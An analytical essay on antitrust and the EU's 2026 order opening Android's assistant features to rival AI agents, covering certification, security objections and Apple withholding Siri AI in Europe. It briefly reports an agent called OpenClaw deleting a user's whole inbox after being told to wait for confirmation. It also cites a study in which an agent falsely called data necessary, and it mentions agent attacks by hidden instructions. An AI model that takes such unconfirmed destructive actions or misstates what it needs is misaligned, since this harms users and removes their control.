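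The company will argue that it forces nobody to use its agent. The EU has largely rejected that defence since the Media Player case, and the 2026 guidelines add that letting users remove a product is generally not enough. American courts are more open to it, especially when the added product is free and people can use rival products alongside it.

The claimant's better argument is that a user who switches the agent off still cannot have ChatGPT do the same job. Someone who wants an assistant to find a friend's address in a message and order a taxi must use the company's agent or go without.

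But this argument lets the company say that it is refusing to share its technology, not tying two products. The US Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its rivals. The claimant would reply that the company designed restrictions like those in Windows into its product to weaken competitors. A court could accept either description, and an American claimant could well lose at this point.

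In European law, the Android Auto ruling offers a way around the problem, but it only partly fits Android's action channel. Any developer can offer actions through the channel, but in mid-2026 only Google's assistant could call them. An authority could treat the whole channel as a platform built for others to use. Google could answer that it never opened the calling side to anyone else. If the court agreed with Google, the authority would probably need to meet the stricter conditions from the Microsoft server case, including proof that access was indispensable.

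### Foreclosure when rivals are popular

The company's best evidence may be the success of rivals such as ChatGPT, which had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with a claim that nobody can compete with Gemini or Siri.

The answer depends on how the court defines the market. Suppose that 30 million people in the country use rival chatbots every week, and 10 million use the company's agent to carry out tasks in their apps:

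| Market | Weekly users of rivals | Weekly users of the company's agent | Company's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All AI assistants | 30 million | 10 million | 25% |
| Agents that act across apps on the phone | 0 | 10 million | 100% |

For a tying claim under American law, the claimant must show that the narrower market exists and prove harm in it. The government failed to do this for browsers in 2001. The company would point out that an assistant can also order dinner through a website, using a browser in a data centre instead of the phone's apps. Many tasks can be done this way, so the claim is strongest for those that depend on something stored only on the phone, such as finding a message or changing a setting.

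In Europe, the authority would need only specific evidence that the restriction could exclude rivals. It could give each assistant the same hundred tasks and count how many each completes, or study how often people abandon a rival assistant after asking for something it can't do. Scott Morton adds that assistants improve through use, so a rival that cannot perform tasks also lacks the usage it would need to get better at them. The popularity of some chat apps does not refute this, because those apps may still be losing the more valuable part of the market.

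### Security as a defence

The *Epic* ruling helps the company here. The appeals court accepted that Apple's restrictions on apps made the iPhone more secure and private, and that this benefited competition by distinguishing the iPhone from Android phones. Under its approach, the claimant must then offer an alternative that works virtually as well without costing much more, or persuade the court that the harm outweighs the benefit.

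In Europe the company must prove that no less restrictive measure would work, which is difficult if its own agent is vulnerable to the same hidden instructions as a rival's. Its case would be stronger with test results showing that its agent resisted attacks that rivals' agents did not, and with a published standard that its own agent also had to meet.

Certification is the obvious less restrictive alternative to a total ban. The Android measures that Google must complete by August 2027 will show whether it works, and American claimants could use the results. The defence that only a total ban can protect users will be much less believable if certified assistants cause few incidents in Europe, and stronger in both Europe and the United States if they cause many.

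### A rival agent as the new browser

The claimant could also bring a separate American claim that the company is protecting its monopoly in operating systems. This claim would not require proof of harm in a new market for agents. Under the 2001 Microsoft judgment, it would be enough to show that excluding an early-stage threat was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly's survival.

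An agent could be such a threat if it worked on every phone and carried over the user's history, preferences and habits. Suppose changing phones costs a person the equivalent of €150 in lost purchases and inconvenience. The company can then charge up to €150 more than an equally good competitor before that person leaves. If a rival agent cuts that cost to €50, the company can charge only €50 more. On sales of 10 million phones a year, it could lose as much as €1 billion. It would have a reason to block the rival agent even if it made no money from its own agent.

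The industry seems to take the possibility seriously. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services, testified at the Google remedy hearing in 2025 that people might not need an iPhone in ten years because of AI.

The comparison with browsers has a weakness, though. Netscape threatened Windows because developers could write programs for the browser instead of the operating system. An agent that taps buttons in existing iPhone and Android apps still needs those apps and the operating systems they run on. Both systems already have nearly all the important apps, so the agent might make switching between them easier without helping a third system enter the market. The threat would be greater if agents dealt directly with airlines, shops and banks online, because a new device could then be useful without a large app store. This theory seems the most promising one under American law, but it depends on a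 forecast of how people will use agents.

### How long the case would take

| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US search case against Google | Lawsuit, October 2020 | Ruling that Google broke the law, August 2024 | 3 years 10 months |
| Same case | Lawsuit, October 2020 | Remedy, September 2025 | 4 years 11 months |
| US case against Apple | Lawsuit, March 2024 | Still awaiting trial, September 2026 | 2 years 6 months so far |
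| EU case over Android | Complaint, March 2013 | Final judgment, July 2026 | 13 years 4 months |
| EU interim order on WhatsApp | New terms, October 2025 | Order, June 2026 | Under 8 months |

If the rival filed its American suit in January 2027 and the case moved at the pace of the search case, it would win a ruling in late 2030 and a remedy in late 2031, with the appeal still to come. The agents available in 2027 will probably be obsolete by then. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures* discusses the work of the researcher Carla Farinhas, who argues that long investigations let harmful practices become so entrenched that the final decision cannot reverse them. She wants competition authorities to use interim measures alongside the DMA.

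The Commission could act quickly against Meta because it had to decide only whether an infringement seemed likely at first sight. A decision made that quickly in the hypothetical case would leave most of the difficult questions unresolved, including coercion, market definition and security, because they need evidence that takes time to gather.

### Whether an app's lost security is competitive harm

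So far the claimant has been a rival assistant. Signal would complain instead that the company's agent makes Signal's messages less private. Under competition law, privacy and security count as part of a product's quality, but the usual question is whether a loss of quality resulted from weakened competition.

Signal's claim would be strong if the company hid its own messaging app from the agent but did not hide Signal. The company would be making a competitor's product worse while protecting its own, much as Microsoft made rival browsers harder to use. An authority could compare the two apps, and the company would struggle to explain why only one deserved protection.

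The claim is much weaker if the agent reads every messenger, including the company's own. Signal could argue that equal treatment hurts it most, because privacy is its main selling point, while people choose other messengers for their features or because their friends use them. If no app can promise privacy, messengers stop competing on it. The argument is sensible, but no court seems to have accepted a closely similar one, and Signal would have to show that people left or never joined because of the agent.

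European law also prohibits dominant companies from imposing unfair terms on their customers. Germany's competition authority used this approach in 2019 when it restricted how Facebook combined people's data. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that such an authority may consider a breach of data protection law when deciding whether a company has abused its position. An authority could therefore challenge an agent that reads private messages without valid consent, even if no rival is harmed. The US Sherman Act has no close equivalent, because it does not prohibit a monopolist from simply offering worse terms.

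Lost security could also matter in the rival assistant's case. If the company defends its exclusive access on privacy grounds, the court should consider how the company's own agent affects the security of users' messages. That could defeat the defence, but it would not protect Signal, because the usual remedy would give the rival the same access.

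## The 2026 order to open Android to rival assistants

The European Commission took less than six months to order Google to open Android to rival assistants, because under Article 6(7) of the DMA it did not have to argue over market definition, coercion or harm. Proving a tying claim in court could take the developer of a rival assistant years. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, so the order affects most of the people a new assistant could reach there.

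The Commission opened the case, DMA.100220, on 27 January 2026. It sent Google draft measures on 27 April, took comments until 13 May and adopted the final decision on 16 July. It issued 32 pages of measures that month but had not published its full reasoning by 22 July. In the Apple cases, the Commission had tried to correct solutions Apple had already designed. Google had not yet disclosed how it would apply Article 6(7) to AI features, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*, so the Commission was giving it directions in advance.

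### What the eleven features do

Two features concern how a user opens an assistant. A long press on the home button or navigation handle opens Google's Circle to Search, which receives a screenshot and details of the open app and can show its results over that app. The order lets another company's service respond to the long press instead and receive the same information.

The other is the wake word. In *A big win for Android interoperability*, Nibeaudeau (2026), who develops the Android app for the free smart-home software Home Assistant, explains how Google's version works. A small model on the low-power chip listens in an isolated process that has no network connection and can't pass on audio until it detects a likely wake word. A larger model on the main processor then checks the result.

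Home Assistant could not use that chip, so it listened with the main processor, which raised battery use from about 1% to 15%. The app also needed full access to the microphone and had to be the default assistant, so its users gave up Gemini. Because Google's restriction made the rival less private and less convenient, opening this feature should improve both competition and privacy.

Three features give assistants context. The first is the central store of searchable data from apps, which Google had let only the default assistant use. The second, "ambient data", is a live feed from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. The third, "context-aware intelligence", combines such inputs with processing power and a place on the screen for suggestions. For example, Google's Magic Cue uses it to offer a flight number during a phone call.

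Three more let an assistant act:

- **Structured integration** lets it call the actions that apps offer. The order includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone.
- **Screen automation** lets it operate an app by tapping and typing.
- **System integration** lets it change settings such as brightness, Bluetooth or "do not disturb".

Google calls its system for screen automation Computer Control. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes how an assistant with a special permission asks to operate up to six apps, and Android asks the user to agree. The assistant then works from repeated screenshots, and only one session can run at a time. According to the documentation, only assistants preloaded by the phone maker can use the system. 9to5Google found that in an early version on Pixel phones, the Google app was the only one on the list of allowed apps.

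The last three features cover resources. Rivals get guaranteed performance from the small AI models that come with Android, and they can run their own models and keep working in the background on the same terms as Google. The order does not require phone makers to add hardware. It also does not cover the data centres that do much of an assistant's computing, so small developers still have to pay for those themselves.

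Wolters Kluwer counts twelve features rather than eleven because, like the April draft, it lists access to Google's own apps separately. The European Commission now includes those apps under structured integration. The Commission did drop one feature from the draft, which would have let other apps contribute to Google's own suggestions. The final order only helps rivals offer their own suggestions.

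For all eleven features, Google must provide access free of charge on all makers' Android phones, and that access must work as well as Google's own. Google may not reserve a feature for the default assistant. When it adds a function to a feature for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time.

### Whose consent each feature needs

The user can always refuse an assistant access to a feature, but the app's developer can do so only in some cases. In the table, "no" means that, according to the Commission's explanation of the order, access to an app's contents depends on the user alone.

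| Feature | User's consent | Consent of the other app's developer | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long press of the home button | Yes | No | No |
| Wake word | Yes | No other app involved | No |
| Central store of app data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ambient data | Yes | No | No |
| Structured integration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Screen automation | Yes | No | Yes |
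| System integration | Yes | No other app involved | Yes |
| Android's on-device models | Yes | No other app involved | No |
| A rival's own on-device models | Yes | No other app involved | No |
| Background execution | Yes | No other app involved | No |

Six of the eleven features can pass on what another app contains or shows, and only two of those six need the agreement of that app's developer. The developer of a messaging app can refuse those two by storing nothing in the central store and offering no actions, but the order gives it no other way to refuse. An assistant with the user's permission could still read the app's messages from the screen.

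It is less clear whether a developer can open an app's content to some assistants and not others. In Daring Fireball's *Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android & Sharing of Google Search* (2026), the Apple commentator John Gruber says he thinks that if the workplace chat app Slack opened its content to Gemini, Google could not let Slack refuse every other assistant. The Commission describes the shared data as what apps and users "have chosen to share with other AI assistants", which doesn't settle the question.

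If developers could open their apps to Gemini alone, Google might persuade the most popular ones to do so, and rivals would be shut out again. But a bank may have good reasons to trust one assistant and not another. The order binds Google, not app developers such as Slack or the bank, so a developer can at least refuse all assistants.

### Why an app cannot refuse screen automation

Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers that they are "fully in control" of structured integration, but that the preloaded assistant "is in control" when it uses Computer Control. Google's guidance describes no setting that lets developers keep such an assistant out of their apps.

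Several other parties can refuse:

- The user can decline when Android asks, and 9to5Google found settings to allow automation always, ask every time or never allow it. In May 2026, Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* promised that users would be able to turn on Gemini's automation for specific apps later that year.
- The assistant's maker can limit the apps it will operate.
- An employer can refuse on behalf of its staff. Android 17 blocks automation inside work profiles, the separate area for an employer's apps, unless the employer allows it, according to Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* (2026). Administrators can also switch off structured integration on the devices they manage, as Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* explains.

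Android can already exclude agents from a group of apps, but Google gives that control to employers and not to developers. A hospital can keep agents out of the messaging app on its doctors' work profiles, but the app's developer cannot keep them out for other users. Since the agent relies on screenshots, a developer could try to stop it from seeing the app by blocking screen capture, as Signal does. But Google does not promise that this will work, and it could also interfere with ordinary screenshots.

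The second refusal may weaken as the order takes effect. Google limits Gemini's automation to selected apps, and Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* advises users not to use it for emergencies or tasks involving sensitive information. The April draft barred Google from restricting rivals to particular uses. If the final rules do the same, a rival could offer to operate banking or messaging apps that Gemini does not operate.

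### What changed between April and July

The final order gives Google more control, more time and more freedom over the design.

| Point | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive features | Open to any app, subject to user consent and narrow integrity measures | Google may require certification for five |
| Interfaces | Often required Google to open or create specific ones | More often requires only that rivals get the same function |
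| Public reports | All progress reports, when due | Only the final report on each feature, with others if the Commission asks |
| Deadlines | 1 January 2027 for most features, mid-2027 for a few | 1 August 2027, and 1 August 2028 for several wake words at once |

The change to interfaces affects how anyone can check compliance. In April, the Commission wanted Google to "create an API or open existing APIs" so that rivals could install their own wake-word models. The final text requires only "the ability to enrol a sound model". Outsiders can call and test an API, but if Google only has to deliver a result, the Commission must compare how well Gemini and its rivals perform, and Google can dispute the cause of any difference.

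Disputes over whether Google favours its own assistant could be hard to settle. When several AI models compete for the same chip, lower-priority tasks slow down disproportionately, according to research that Wolters Kluwer cites. If a rival's wake word takes twice as long to respond as "Hey Google", the cause might be favouritism or heavy demand on the chip. The Apple decision reduced such disputes by setting figures for the speed and delay of direct Wi-Fi connections, but the Android draft had no comparable figures for the wake word.

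An advantage of the looser wording is that Google can redesign a dangerous interface without asking the Commission to amend its order, provided that rivals still get an equally good result. Google also still has a general duty to supply complete, accurate and well-documented APIs wherever they are relevant to the measures. This seems a reasonable trade-off for fast-changing software, but it makes independent testing more important, and the Commission weakened that testing by cutting the public reports.

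Wolters Kluwer uses two terms from political science to describe the result. In "fire alarm" oversight, outsiders watch for problems and alert the regulator, while in "police patrol" oversight the regulator has to search for them itself. Fewer public reports push the Commission toward police patrol oversight, which needs more staff. But rival developers will be able to test early versions of the Android features, so they should notice obvious failures before August 2027.

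### How certification will work

Google may restrict five features to assistants that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. These "restricted features" are the central store, context-aware intelligence, structured integration, screen automation and system integration. The programme has a fixed timetable:

1. By 1 February 2027, Google must publish draft terms for comment.
2. By 1 May 2027, it must publish the final terms and start accepting applications.
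3. It must complete each assessment within four weeks of receiving the application.

A developer that applied on the first day should have an answer by the end of May, about two months before the features open. Independent certifiers can also assess applicants. The criteria must be objective and the same for everyone, and Google may not add commercial requirements such as a fee for access.

Some of the criteria are vague. An applicant's assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act autonomously on a user's wishes, and it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The developer must also keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems. A tester can measure how often an assistant follows hidden instructions, but someone still has to decide what counts as "adequately" hardened.

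The reasoning requirement could prevent a simple voice assistant that only follows fixed commands from qualifying as an AI assistant, even though it may be safer than one that plans for itself. The order has a separate procedure for other kinds of services, which may solve this problem for projects like Home Assistant. How easily they get through that procedure will depend on the terms Google writes.

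Updates could cause more trouble because AI developers replace their models often, and a new model may resist attacks better or worse than the old one. If Google required a four-week assessment for each new model and a rival released one every three months, the rival would spend nearly a third of the year waiting to offer its latest version. Exempting updates would avoid the delay but would let a developer certify one model and then run another. A quick repeat of the security tests would be a sensible compromise.

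### Google's power over its competitors

Wolters Kluwer argues that certification lets Google "keep one of its gates for a bit longer". The five restricted features cover most of what an assistant needs to understand a request and carry it out. A rival that fails certification can have a wake word and run in the background, but it cannot use the official channels for tasks such as ordering dinner.

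Google also approves the independent certifiers, chooses the body that hears appeals and can revoke a certification. It can temporarily suspend a certified assistant when it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. Wolters Kluwer objects that the order does not define how strong the evidence must be, and adds that Google's automated systems for disabling harmful apps have flagged harmless ones before.

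Google clearly needs some power to suspend assistants. If an attacker found a way to make an assistant empty people's bank accounts, Google should not have to wait for the Commission before suspending it. But Google would be suspending a competitor of Gemini, and even a two-week suspension made by mistake could drive users away. A neutral body could review each suspension within a few days without delaying the emergency response. Since Google picks the appeals body, that body's independence will matter as much as the criteria.

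*Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), written by Google security engineers, complains that independent certifiers could approve assistants "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". The paper accepts outside assessments but argues that Google should make the final decision. It seems to exaggerate the certifiers' freedom, because Google approves the certifiers and can later revoke or suspend an assistant. Google apparently loses only a veto over each approval. Independent certifiers are meant to remove that veto, because Google would otherwise judge every company trying to replace Gemini.

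The engineers are more persuasive about the state of the science. The European standards body ETSI published its first baseline security standard for AI systems only in December 2025, and the engineers say it does not yet cover the dangers specific to agents. Certifiers will therefore have to use new and incomplete tests. Google would have the same problem if it made every decision itself.

### Two openings that certification leaves

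Kleidermacher and Liderman also identify two ways for an assistant to get sensitive access without certification. First, the order requires a way for users to bypass the programme and grant even screen automation to an uncertified app. Second, ambient data is not a restricted feature, so certification does not apply to the live feeds from the microphone, camera and screen.

The bypass lets people install an experimental assistant or one from a small charity, and it stops Google from having the final say over what they run on their own phones. It also weakens Wolters Kluwer's criticism, since a rival that fails certification still has a way to reach users. But a company can hardly build a mass-market product that depends on a setting with security warnings.

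A criminal posing as a bank employee might talk a frightened customer through changing the same setting, and the criminal's app could then operate the real banking app. Google could add a waiting period or block the change during a phone call, but the order also forbids needless friction, so such obstacles would have to be strictly necessary. The bank cannot opt out, so its customers' safety would depend on how well Google and the Commission balance fraud protection against ease of use.

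The treatment of ambient data is harder to defend. An assistant needs certification to use the phone's system for turning screen contents into suggestions, but not to receive the screen contents themselves. For Signal, access to the screen contents is the greater danger, because a company could copy private messages without using the suggestion system.

Google's engineers describe this as "continuous, hidden background access". The word "hidden" is doubtful, because the Commission says that rivals get the feeds under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google, and Nibeaudeau notes that Google can still show privacy indicators and let users withdraw access. But an indicator doesn't warn the person at the other end of the conversation. Google's own services already receive these feeds, but that doesn't make it safe to give them to any app whose developer wants them. The Commission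 could have made ambient data a sixth restricted feature without shutting out serious competitors.

Google gathered twelve outside experts to sign the engineers' statement. Several work for companies that test or certify products and might gain business from a stricter programme, but such companies also know the subject well, so their warnings may still be right. Hirst (2026), in *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*, reports that the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, had already rejected Google's privacy and security objections to the Commission's July decisions, saying that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the data they share. Her assurance goes too far, because uncertified apps can receive what is on the screen.

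### The argument over equal access

Before the Commission adopted the order, the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) had argued for its underlying principle, that regulation must give rival AI services access to the operating system equivalent to the gatekeeper's own. Bruegel cited earlier work by Scott Morton and colleagues. Equivalent access can still be subject to standards, so certification is compatible with this argument if Google applies the criteria fairly.

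Google replies that Android was already open enough. *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, its statement on the day of the decision, said that AI assistants could safely use Android's capabilities, with phone makers playing a key role in vetting them. For instance, a rival could strike a deal with Samsung to have its assistant preinstalled with deeper access than a downloaded app has.

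Phone makers have a reason to vet their partners, because customers will blame them for a breach. But they also choose partners for commercial reasons, and a small developer may have nothing to offer Samsung. Unlike the deals, the order helps assistants that users choose for themselves. Replacing private negotiation with certification under published criteria seems an improvement, as long as the criteria are at least as strict on security as the phone makers' vetting.

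The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes the whole approach. In its comments on the draft, ITIF (2026) argued that the Commission had designated Android, not AI assistants, under the DMA, so it should not promote competition between assistants. The wording of Article 6(7) weighs against this argument, because it gives rights to any provider of services that needs features of a designated operating system.

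ITIF also wants "effective interoperability" to mean only what an equally efficient competitor needs to compete. Courts use a similar idea in some antitrust cases, but Article 6(7) requires access to the same features that the gatekeeper's own services have. A regulator applying ITIF's test would have to work out how much worse a rival's access could be while still allowing an equally efficient competitor to compete. EU legislators wanted the DMA to avoid that kind of inquiry.

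The think tank's point about incentives deserves more weight. If Google spends €100 million on a new way for Gemini to understand what a user is doing, OpenAI gets the same function free on the same day. Google may then invest less or launch the function only outside Europe. It would still benefit from the investment, because better features make Android phones more attractive and Gemini might use them better than its rivals. Nobody knows how large the disincentive will be, but it is likely to be greatest for functions that mainly help assistants and do little to sell phones.

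A more practical worry is battery life, which ITIF expects to be shorter if several assistants work in the background. Home Assistant's figures suggest that listening for wake words could instead use less power, because an app that now uses the main processor could switch to the low-power chip. Running large models for six assistants at once could still drain the battery faster. The order requires equal rules for background work, so Google can limit every assistant's use as long as the same limits apply to Gemini.

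After the final decision, ITIF (2026) warned that American politicians would face pressure to respond under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against foreign trade practices. This warning could affect how firmly the Commission enforces the order, but it has no bearing on whether the order is sound.

### Whether Europeans could end up with less

Dirk Auer, an economist and lawyer at ICLE, a research centre critical of the order, predicts in *EU's Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026) that the order could leave Europeans with fewer assistants. Gruber says this might happen if Google removed Gemini's deep access from phones in the EU and made Gemini an ordinary app, because there would then be no special access to share.

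Gruber himself isn't sure that the order would allow this, since the Commission wrote it assuming that Google would build new interfaces. Equality by withdrawal would fit the logic of Article 6(7) and protect Signal better than the order does. But Google would remove features that Europeans already use and lose an advantage over phones whose assistants can do less.

He thinks it more likely that Google will build everything and no major assistant will use it, because it works only on Android and only in the EU. Something similar happened when Apple created interfaces for rival browser engines, the software that displays web pages. By July 2026, no company had released a rival engine for the iPhone. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because users would hardly notice an engine that does much the same job as Apple's, whereas the ability to act in their apps would make an assistant a different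 product. Home Assistant already plans to use the new wake-word system, but it is a small project, and its plans don't show what OpenAI will do.

Google can require certification for the five restricted features and suspend offenders, so Gruber's claim that it may apply "no checks and balances" to other companies' assistants is wrong for those features. The claim is closer to the truth for ambient data.

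### Whether agents justify a different rule

Certification means examining each company, but the Commission told Apple in 2025 that such examinations were not part of Article 6(7). Wolters Kluwer calls this a "blatant contradiction", especially because criteria such as the developer's security policies come close to judging whether Google can trust the developer, a ground the Commission had refused to accept from Apple.

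Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission probably sees agents as riskier than headphones or watches. That would be reasonable, since faulty headphones might expose a conversation or some notifications, while an agent with screen automation can read one app and send its contents through another. An agent's behaviour also depends on the text it reads, so a company can't show that it is safe just by publishing the code, and some examination of each agent seems unavoidable.

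The Commission's conditions for Apple's protective measures offer one way to reconcile the two decisions. Those measures had to be strictly necessary, apply equally to Apple's own services and be open to independent checks. A certification programme could meet those conditions if Google published its tests, let outsiders repeat them and put Gemini through them as well. If Google exempted Gemini, the programme would amount to the trust-based judgement that the Commission had ruled out.

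In April, *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from the free-market think-tank network EPICENTER, had proposed a different basis for certification. Every app would get ordinary access, but deep access would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Certification would then depend on public rules instead of criteria that Google drafts. Because the Act covers digital products in general, certifiers would still need specific tests for agents.

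Neither programme would protect the guarantees an app makes to its users unless its criteria required assistants to respect the app's restrictions. Google could refuse to certify any assistant that reads screens an app has marked as private, and apply the same condition to Gemini. The criteria that Wolters Kluwer quotes concern the assistant's abilities and its resistance to attack. Developers such as Signal will be able to ask for additional criteria when Google publishes its draft terms.

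### What has happened since July

Google had two months from the decision to report its plans to the Commission, and must report monthly after that. The features will come with Android 18, the next major version, so in late 2026 Computer Control was still available only to preloaded assistants.

Some supporting work is visible in a test version of Android 17 from the end of August. It had a dashboard that tracks the AI agents on a phone, including those from other companies, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026). The dashboard could help a user notice that an assistant had opened the wrong app. But it can't protect a message that the assistant has already read, and the person who sent the message never sees the dashboard.

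On 28 September 2026, Alphabet and Google Ireland also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, confirms that the case concerns the order on AI assistants, not the separate order on search data that the European Commission issued the same day. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) had noted that both decisions were open to judicial review.

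Filing the case does not suspend the order. Google would have to request a suspension separately and show that it could not wait for a judgment. The General Court took four years to rule on the 2018 Android decision, and Apple's challenges to the orders it received were still pending after more than a year. Unless the court moves much faster this time, Google will have to open the features in August 2027 before it knows whether the Commission had the power to require it.

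## Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI from European iPhones, 2026

On 8 June 2026, the day it presented Siri AI, Apple said that it would leave the assistant out of iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 in the European Union. Google, which has the same interoperability duty for Android as Apple has for iOS, left Gemini on European phones while it contested the Android order.

### What Apple held back

Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) lists what European iPhone and iPad users would miss, including a new app for returning to earlier conversations, writing tools, a Siri mode in the iPhone's camera and a more capable version of Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the user sees. Siri AI is also unavailable on their Apple Watches, because the watch version needs an iPhone that has Siri AI. Europeans can still use Siri AI on Macs and on the Vision Pro headset.

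The Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS under the DMA but not the Mac's operating system, so Apple has no obligations to rivals under Article 6(7) on the Mac. The commentary *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* finds Apple's safety argument a little hollow given this difference, because AI assistants also carry risks on the Mac, which is a fairly open system. This criticism is strong against the claim that Siri AI itself is too dangerous for Europeans, but weaker against Apple's actual complaint about the access it would have to give other companies' assistants on the phone.

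In March, months before Apple's decision, Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported that iOS 27 would let several outside assistants work with Siri, as ChatGPT already did. But answering questions that Siri passes on does not by itself let an assistant read the screen or act in other apps.

### Two accounts of the same talks

According to Apple, EU regulators rejected everything it proposed over several months. Its main proposal was an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent, which would give rival assistants the capabilities of Siri AI without direct access to the phone. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in Europe while it introduced the intermediary gradually over 18 months.

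The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave a different account the next day. Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, quotes him as saying that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution. During that time, Regnier said, no other agent would have had the same chance as Siri AI with iPhone users. He compared the request to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit. He also said Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

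Neither Apple nor the Commission has published the proposals or the correspondence, so outsiders cannot check who is right. Both sides say that they were in contact, that Apple asked for about 18 months and that the Commission refused. It is unclear what rivals would have received on the first day. Apple's description is fair if ChatGPT could have searched messages and calendars at launch and gained other powers in stages, while Regnier's is fair if it would have received nothing until the 18 months were over. Counting from the release of iOS 27 in September 2026, that period would have ended in March 2028.

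Apple also claimed that the regulators wanted any AI system to be able to act on a phone without the user continuing to see and control what it did. The Android draft of April 2026 allows a partial check of this claim. Scott Morton describes the draft as letting rivals operate apps "under user supervision", but it also let them act without switching to the app, so a user might not see each step. Whether the Commission asked for the same on iOS is unknown.

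The Commission's refusal seems inconsistent with its treatment of Google, which got until August 2027 to open most of the Android features while Gemini kept its existing access. The legal explanation is that the Commission, in its 2025 decision on Apple's request process, expected Apple to build interoperability into new features from the start. The difference still creates a poor incentive for the next gatekeeper, because Google launched first, waited for an order and received about a year, while Apple asked before launching and received nothing.

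### Apple's objections to the Android draft

Apple had set out its position on 13 May, less than four weeks before the announcement, in a 38-page response to the Android draft. The draft did not bind Apple, but the company wrote that it was "not prepared to make those trade-offs for iOS". The July decision resolved some of Apple's objections but not others.

The draft let an assistant's developer confirm that the user had spoken the wake word and decide when to stop recording. Apple feared that an app would keep listening, or that a shop would hide a signal in its music to wake an app and log the customer's visit. It cited a 2017 Burger King commercial that deliberately activated viewers' Google Home speakers. The July order delays support for multiple simultaneous wake words but does not let Google require certification for them. Constant listening is less of a concern if rivals have to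 use the same isolated listening process as Google, but more wake words will probably still cause more accidental activations.

Under the draft, an assistant summoned over another app would receive a screenshot and could display its own content on top. A malicious assistant summoned over a bank's app could imitate the bank's login page and collect the password. iOS doesn't let apps draw over one another, partly for this reason. The July decision still lets rival assistants draw over other apps when summoned by a long press of the home button, and Google cannot require certification for this. This seems to be Apple's strongest unanswered objection. The Commission did more to address Apple's concern about the central store of app data. Apple had predicted that developers would stop putting data there if any app could search it. The final order requires the developer's consent and allows certification.

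Apple warned that one compromised app could act across the whole phone, and this concern also applied to ordinary mistakes. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted the entire inbox of a director at Meta, who had told it to wait for confirmation. Certification addresses part of this objection, though users can bypass it.

Apple cited a study of 205 people who granted permissions to AI agents. None of them chose appropriately for every type of data, and 90% granted too much. When an agent falsely described data as necessary, 78% went along with it. Apple added that a user cannot consent to risks on behalf of their contacts, an argument close to Signal's. The order relies on the user's consent for all eleven features. The evidence is a serious objection to relying on consent, but it applies equally to the consent an iPhone owner gives to Siri.

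The draft would have had independent bodies vet all assistants, including Google's own, through the same process. Apple rejected both conditions. It wrote that only the platform's owner is responsible for the whole system, and that treating an unknown developer like one of the system's own components was a "false equivalence". Apple got most of what it wanted on vetting, since the July order leaves Google largely in charge of certification. Apple had also warned that a simple game could ask to control other apps. Certification should keep a game from getting that control through the official route, but the game's developer could still ask for the live microphone feed.

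Apple also accused the Commission of four legal errors in its reading of Article 6(7):

| Apple's objection | Its example from the April draft | What the July decision did |
|---|---|---|
| Google would have to create features that its own services don't use | Wake words chosen by the user, and several wake words active at once | Kept the second requirement, with a later deadline |
| The duty would reach software that the operating system doesn't control | Data and actions in YouTube, Maps and Keep | Kept access to Google's main apps |
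| The same software would be both a feature to share and a service that competes for features | Gemini Nano and the Android component behind Google's suggestions | Dropped access to Google's own suggestions, and excluded functions reserved for internal system components |
| Rivals could use features for purposes Google doesn't pursue | Access for all apps and all uses | Allowed certification for five features, which narrows who can use them |

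The objection to multiple wake words is weak. If Google could design a feature to support only one assistant and then offer rivals nothing more, the right to "effective" interoperability would mean little. Apple has a stronger argument about Google's apps. If Gemini fetches a user's email directly from Google's servers, the phone's operating system may play no part, and Article 6(7) may then not apply. The court may settle this question in Google's pending challenge.

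### How the Trusted System Agent would work

Apple has published no technical design for the intermediary. Its May filing describes what is apparently the same idea under the name "trusted OS agent", and the process would run roughly like this:

1. The user summons ChatGPT, for example, by the same means as Siri.
2. ChatGPT works out what the user wants and sends a request in ordinary language to Apple's agent.
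3. Apple's agent, running inside the protected part of the system, narrows the request, limits the data that ChatGPT will receive and leaves out especially sensitive screens.
4. It checks the proposed action, asks the user to confirm it where appropriate, and carries it out.

Apple argues that developers would then compete on the quality of their AI rather than on privileged access. They would also have less to build, because Apple's agent would turn their requests into reliable actions. The design also has security advantages. A bank's app would have to deal with one agent instead of six, and a careless developer could not leak the contents of a user's screen if it never received them.

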